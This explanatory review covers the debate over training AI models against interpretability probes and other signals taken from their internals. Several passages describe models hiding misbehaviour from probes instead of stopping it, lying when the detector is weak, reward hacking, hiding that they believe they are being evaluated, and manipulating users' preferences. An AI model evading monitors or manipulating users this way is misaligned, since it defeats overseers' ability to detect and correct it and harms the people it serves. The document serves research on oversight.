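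This is the most encouraging result so far for protecting preferences, but the recommender had few ways to cheat. It chose among only six kinds of list, and its training could not alter the network that estimated tastes. It could also exploit little in the simulated users besides their tastes and their expectations about future items. It could not make them anxious or lie to them, so the simulation could not have shown influence moving to those routes. The same is true of the path-specific recommender that Farquhar and colleagues simulated. Nobody seems to have tried either method on real users.

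### Reading persuasion in a conversation

Existing probes can detect changes in a person during a conversation. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) used linear probes on a language model's activations to tell whether one speaker had persuaded the other. On one dataset, the best probe classified 91% of individual turns and 95% of whole conversations correctly. Most of the conversations ended in persuasion, however, which makes the 95% less impressive. A probe that saw each turn without its context labelled most turns as persuaded and still did well on whole conversations.

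Such a probe doesn't distinguish good arguments from manipulation. It also detects persuasion only once the persuasion is visible in the conversation, but a probe penalty needs a prediction before then.

Researchers have better tools for checking the result of this training, and none of them depends on the chatbot's activations. Akbulut and colleagues compared people who talked to a model with people who read fixed information cards. They recorded whether participants became more confident in a belief or switched sides, and whether they acted on what they had heard. In Moore's method, people report their beliefs throughout a conversation, which shows when each belief changed. The method also includes a simulated person whose explicit beliefs are updated by each message, so a researcher could compare a probe's reading with a known answer.

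The booking setting would suit a direct test. Researchers could train one chatbot with a penalty on a probe of how much the user wants the trip and another without it, then count how often each falsely confirms a booking or tries to discourage the user. This would be fairly cheap with simulated users but much harder with real people, since Williams and colleagues considered repeated deployment and retraining very costly and, for the situations they studied, possibly unethical.

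## The dispute over training on interpretability signals

Many AI safety researchers think that nobody should train a model against a probe, whatever the probe measures. They expect the training to fail and to leave the probe unable to detect the failure. Other researchers think this position rejects a promising method because of assumptions that hardly anyone has tested.

### The warning

Yudkowsky gave an early version of the warning in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. He wrote that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces "unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect". The list concerns systems so powerful that people must align them correctly on the first critical try. An unnoticed detector failure is especially dangerous with such systems because nobody gets to learn from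 the mistake.

In March 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, turned the warning into a prohibition, calling training on interpretability techniques "the most forbidden technique". Byrnes quotes the passage in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. Mowshowitz argued that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the method that produced it or on the technique they use to analyse that method, because they need that technique to detect misbehaviour. He was responding to Baker and colleagues, who had found that penalising a model's written reasoning about cheating can teach it to keep cheating without writing about it.

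Under this rule, the news app's designer could train on clicks or readers' survey answers. She could look at the probe's estimate of a reader's taste for partisan politics, but not include it in the reward or the loss.

The argument depends on three claims: that developers have no other good way to detect the misbehaviour, that a network can learn to hide it more easily than to stop it, and that the damage spreads from the probe to other tools. Whether each claim is true could vary between systems.

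### Whether developers have another check

A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that a developer who trains on a model's behaviour can still examine its written reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still examine the activations behind it. A developer who trains on the activations has nothing deeper left to examine. If the bad readings then disappear, the model may only have learned to hide what caused them.

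Nanda doubts that this check is worth much yet. In February 2026 he wrote that he did not trust any existing lie detector, and that Anthropic's uses of interpretability in its safety reports were experimental. He also wrote that all training pushes a model towards some proxy for what its developers want. By convention, developers may optimise a model's behaviour but not its written reasoning. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid it on internals, and thinks that whether to treat them differently depends on facts that nobody has established.

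The designer of a preference probe has more outside checks than the designer of a lie detector, because the harm can be observed in people. She can measure whether readers' tastes changed by surveying them before and after, or by giving a random group a different feed. These checks work regardless of what has happened inside the network. But surveys are slow, and they can't show whether the app chose its posts *because* they would change people's tastes. Activations might provide evidence about that, so training against them could still deprive the designer of evidence she can't easily replace.

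### Whether hiding is easier than changing

*The Story So Far*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, applies this claim to a company that penalises an AI for using its representation of race in hiring decisions. If race helps with tasks the company still rewards, the AI can keep using it in a rotated or dispersed form.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides related evidence from models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. These methods had a different aim from a probe penalty, so the result shows only that training meant to remove something from a model often hides it instead.

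Nanda replies that gradient descent usually takes the path of least resistance. If a model can do well on its task only by breaking a safeguard, the safeguard has to be very robust. If the model can also do well by behaving as intended, the safeguard only has to be harder to break than the intended behaviour is to adopt, which he considers much easier to achieve.

Having a good alternative to deception does not always stop a model from deceiving. Cundy and Gleave's models could always tell the truth, but with a weak detector most of their replies were lies. For the news app, a mediocre probe might be enough to prevent manipulation of readers who already like what the app offers, but not of readers it can keep only by changing their preferences.

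Repeatedly training against an interpretability tool may make hidden bad behaviour more likely. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, a forum post, compares the process to natural selection. Training against the tool removes the bad behaviours it detects, and further training for capability then creates new ones. After many rounds, the bad behaviours that remain are those the tool misses.

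The post proposes allowing a company to train on interpretability signals once, under two conditions. The company must run its safety evaluations on the model from before that training and make that version as widely available as the new one. The news app's designer could keep such a version and use her probe on it to learn whether training for clicks had produced manipulation. But this wouldn't show that the new version was safe. A recommender that keeps learning from new clicks would also soon need another round of training against the probe.

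Byrnes accepts that the warning against training on interpretability signals applies to today's language models, and makes an exception only for designs in which the reward can't directly change the beliefs that the probe reads.

### Whether the damage spreads

Wehner and Fritz compared training on a probe with the kind of training that Mowshowitz allows. In their toxicity experiment, they selected the preferred replies for DPO with a text-only classifier in one version, a single probe in another, and ten probes in a third. They then tested two probes held out of training and fitted two new ones to the trained model.

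| What chose the preferred replies | Toxic replies | AUC of probes kept out of training | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The text classifier reduced toxicity the most, from 23%, but training on its choices also damaged the probes the most. Wehner and Fritz suggest that to learn preferences that come from a probe, a model has to keep representing toxic and harmless replies differently. Each result comes from one training run, so the differences could be partly due to chance. Still, the result undermines the assumption that training only on outputs leaves interpretability tools intact.

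When Wehner and Fritz instead included the probe's reading in the loss, they found signs of slight evasion. The probes used in training had an AUC of 0.942–0.958, compared with 0.974 after ordinary training. New probes had an AUC of 0.957–0.973, about the same as after ordinary training.

In Aether's coding experiment, by contrast, training against one detector sometimes made others less accurate. Nanda argues that even when this happens, interpretability methods don't all fail at once. Non-linear probes may still work when linear ones fail, and if all probes fail, a tool that describes activations in words might still work.

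One of his critics worried more about how companies would respond to this uncertainty. The critic expected them to assume that a useful method did not cause hiding until someone proved it did, and called this an "inverted burden of proof". Nanda replied that outside researchers could easily test for hiding, but he thought they would also have to show either that the method had failed at its purpose or that the tool it broke was important.

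### Keeping some measures out of training

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, proposes a narrower rule than Mowshowitz's. He says developers should reserve some measure for checking the model and not train on it or anything remotely similar. This rule permits training against a probe, as long as a good held-out measure remains.

It is hard to tell which measures are similar enough to fail together. Two measures might both get worse when a developer trains against one, or they might miss the same things from the start. Suppose the news app has 100 manipulative posts, and the training probe and a second probe each catch 80 of them. A penalty then eliminates the 80 that the training probe catches. The second probe will catch about 16 of the remaining 20 if the two probes' mistakes are unrelated, but none if they miss the same posts. Its accuracy before training is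 the same in both cases, so the designer has to test how much the mistakes overlap.

*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, similarly proposes using one set of interpretability tools in training and a different set for testing. Tools used in training must use little compute because they run constantly, but developers can examine a model slowly and thoroughly before they release it. The essay acknowledges that the most successful tools so far all rest on the same assumption about how networks represent information, which limits how independent the two sets can be. It also describes all such solutions as hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a leading model.

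One candidate for the expensive check is the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which translates activations into text. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Detecting this belief would be useful when testing for manipulation, because a chatbot that holds it might treat users well only in studies.

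For a preference probe, the held-out measures could include:

- surveys of readers' tastes, beliefs and moods, with some readers randomly assigned to another feed;
- descriptions of the app's activations in words;
- probes for the same taste, fitted to different readers and at different layers.

The extra probes are the easiest of these to run, but the most similar to the probe used in training. The surveys are the least similar, since they don't depend on the network's activations.

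A designer can also make a held-out measure less reliable without putting it in the reward. Suppose she tests each new app, discards it if it fails, and trains another. If every app is manipulative but has a 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 will pass is about 88%. She has selected for apps that pass the test, much as training would have. To limit this, she could decide in advance how many attempts to make, or keep one measure for a single final test.

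### Frozen or updated probes

A designer who trains against a probe can freeze it or keep refitting it as the network changes. Nanda thinks refitting probably makes the penalty more effective, though he worries that it would make the network harder to probe.

A commenter thought the worry was misplaced. If the network moves a concept and a new linear probe finds it again, the commenter argued, that is a reason to expect the next move to be similar, not a sudden change to a form that linear probes can't read. The risk would be about the same each time, so someone willing to take it once should be willing to take it again. Nanda answered that the risks add up, because every refit puts more pressure on "the property of being probeable".

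*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compares training against frozen probes with training against updated ones. Models trained against frozen harmfulness probes stayed above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, but newly fitted probes could still detect harmfulness afterwards. This fits what Nanda expected of frozen probes, since the training defeated the original probe but did not prevent the designer from fitting another.

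After the models were trained against updated probes, new linear probes also worked nearly as well as before. Their AUC went from 0.88 to 0.85–0.87 on one model and from 0.89 to 0.87–0.90 on the other. This is evidence against Nanda's worry about refitting, but it isn't strong, because the training changed only a small set of added weights and a KL penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. The researchers leave open whether the result would hold under stronger optimisation.

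The same experiment shows one possible advantage of training on internals. Deleting the direction associated with refusal from an ordinary Llama 3 8B model raised its harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76. In models trained against updated probes, the same procedure changed the score by between −0.03 and +0.07. These models rarely refused even before the deletion. One of them answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. The procedure therefore had little refusal to remove.

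The type of probe may also matter. Wehner and Fritz cite Gupta and Jenner, who found that models could learn to evade ordinary linear probes during reinforcement learning. Probes that learned which words to attend to, or that used only the highest reading in a text, were harder to evade.

The news app's designer could easily refit a preference probe on old reading histories and survey answers, just as the researchers who trained against harmfulness refitted their probes on the same labelled examples throughout training. But those histories contain only the kinds of post that earlier versions of the app showed. If the current app starts making readers partisan in a new way, the refitted probe may not detect it. The designer would then have to survey readers of the current app, perhaps weeks after they saw the posts, while training continued to change the app.

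### Goodfire and its critics

Much of the recent argument has been about Goodfire, whose essay describes a plan to use interpretability to control what a model learns from each training example. For example, a model trained on solutions to math problems written in the style of a pirate will get better at math and also start to talk like a pirate. Goodfire breaks the resulting update into labeled parts and wants developers to be able to keep the math and reject the pirate talk.

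Goodfire says that the obvious method, deleting the pirate part of each update, fails because the data still favour pirate talk and the network learns another way to produce it. The company avoids fighting gradient descent on principle, and it claims that some methods of changing the updates have held up in its experiments so far.

Critics object that choosing among the parts of an update works only if developers can identify and correctly interpret all of them. Otherwise, they argue, training still pushes the model to learn the unwanted behaviour through the parts developers don't understand. The news app's designer would face this problem if she rejected every update labelled as political persuasion, because updates that made readers anxious might not have that label.

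Other critics worried about Goodfire's business. One commenter on Nanda's post understood that the company planned to charge leading AI companies for help training on model internals, which could damage tools that everyone needs for testing. Nanda doubted that this was the company's main plan, partly because a large lab could rediscover the methods itself, but another commenter couldn't see where else investors expected the profits to come from. In July 2026 Goodfire announced a training platform, Silico, and demonstrated using probes as rewards on it.

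### Changing the activations during training

Some methods use interpretability in training without rewarding a low probe reading, so training doesn't reward fooling a probe. Goodfire names three such methods as inspirations: concept ablation fine-tuning, preventative steering and gradient routing.

*Concept ablation fine-tuning* removes an unwanted concept from the activations while the model trains. If *v* is a direction of length 1 that represents the concept, the model continues its computation with

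*h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

instead of *h*. The activations then have no component along *v*, so training can't teach the model to rely on that direction. After training, the developer stops removing it. Nanda, who worked on the method, says that it "seems to somewhat work" where the model has a good alternative.

In the news app, *v* could represent the predicted change in a reader's taste. Removing *v* would resemble cutting the causal path, because the app would learn to choose posts without using that prediction. But the app could still learn that partisan posts lead to more clicks, even if it never predicts a change in the reader's taste.

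*Preventative steering* does the opposite and adds the unwanted concept during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model then does not have to shift in that direction to fit the data. Suppose the model's activation along some direction starts at 0, and an activation of 3 best fits the training examples. Ordinary training would raise the activation to 3. If the developer adds 3 during training, the model's own activation can stay at 0, and it remains there when the developer removes the addition. If the developer adds 5, training pushes the model's own activation to −2.

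*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested this against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more generally. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may later suggest self-harm in answer to an everyday question. The researchers had a model answer questions once with instructions to be evil and once with instructions to be helpful, and used the average difference in activations as the direction to add.

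The method was very good at preventing general misbehaviour when the model learned from existing examples, and the model's answers stayed coherent. But in reinforcement learning, it could stop the model from learning the task at all. The best method overall in the tests mixed in ordinary training examples that misaligned models predicted much less accurately than an aligned model did. This method didn't alter activations.

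Developers can do something similar with words. In *inoculation prompting*, they tell the model during training that it is a malicious assistant, and remove the instruction afterwards. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that developers of leading models already use this method. As a side effect, the misbehaviour can return when a later instruction resembles the one used in training.

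To use preventative steering on the news app, the designer would need a direction for *trying to change* a reader's taste. Adding the direction for the taste itself would only make the app treat the reader as more partisan than she is. With the right direction, the method might help an app learn from an older, manipulative recommender's records without copying its manipulation. The method looks less promising for an app that learns from readers' clicks on its own recommendations. Such an app uses reinforcement learning, where Kaczér and colleagues had trouble, and it would show manipulative posts to real readers throughout training.

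*Gradient routing* controls where in a network the model learns from each example. Ordinary training moves all the weights θ against the gradient *g*. *Gradient Routing* (2024) multiplies the gradient by a mask *m* that depends on the example, so that a simple version of the update is

θ − η *m* *g*

where η is the size of the step and *m* has a separate value for each weight. A value of 1 lets the example change that weight, and a value of 0 prevents it.

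The designer could keep a probe penalty from changing the weights that represent readers. She could also confine everything the app learns from known cases of manipulation to one part of the network and switch that part off before release. The second method requires her to recognise manipulation in the data, and the app could learn the same tricks in other parts of the network from cases she missed.

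No one seems to have tried any of these methods on a representation of what users want. They remove the reward for fooling a probe, but the designer still has to find the right direction or the right examples.

### What laboratories do now

AI companies have come to rely more on reading activations since Nanda called their uses experimental. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on safety work that can help within about 18 months. The company bases monitors for its deployed models on tools that translate activations into text, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had also turned towards practical problems a year earlier, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

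This is partly because written reasoning is becoming a less useful check. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, such as attacks by AI agents on real computer systems, where it matters what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

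Probes are also becoming practical for monitoring agents. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies cheating, and probes that detect it in real time. A developer could penalize this signal in training, but would then need another way to check for cheating.

It is less clear how close laboratories are to training their main models on such signals. In February, Nanda expected the engineering to be so difficult that laboratories would do it only for a large benefit. A commenter thought the changes would take a few days. Nanda conceded that adding a probe's score to the reward would be easier than he had suggested, but still thought companies would be reluctant to complicate an expensive training run.
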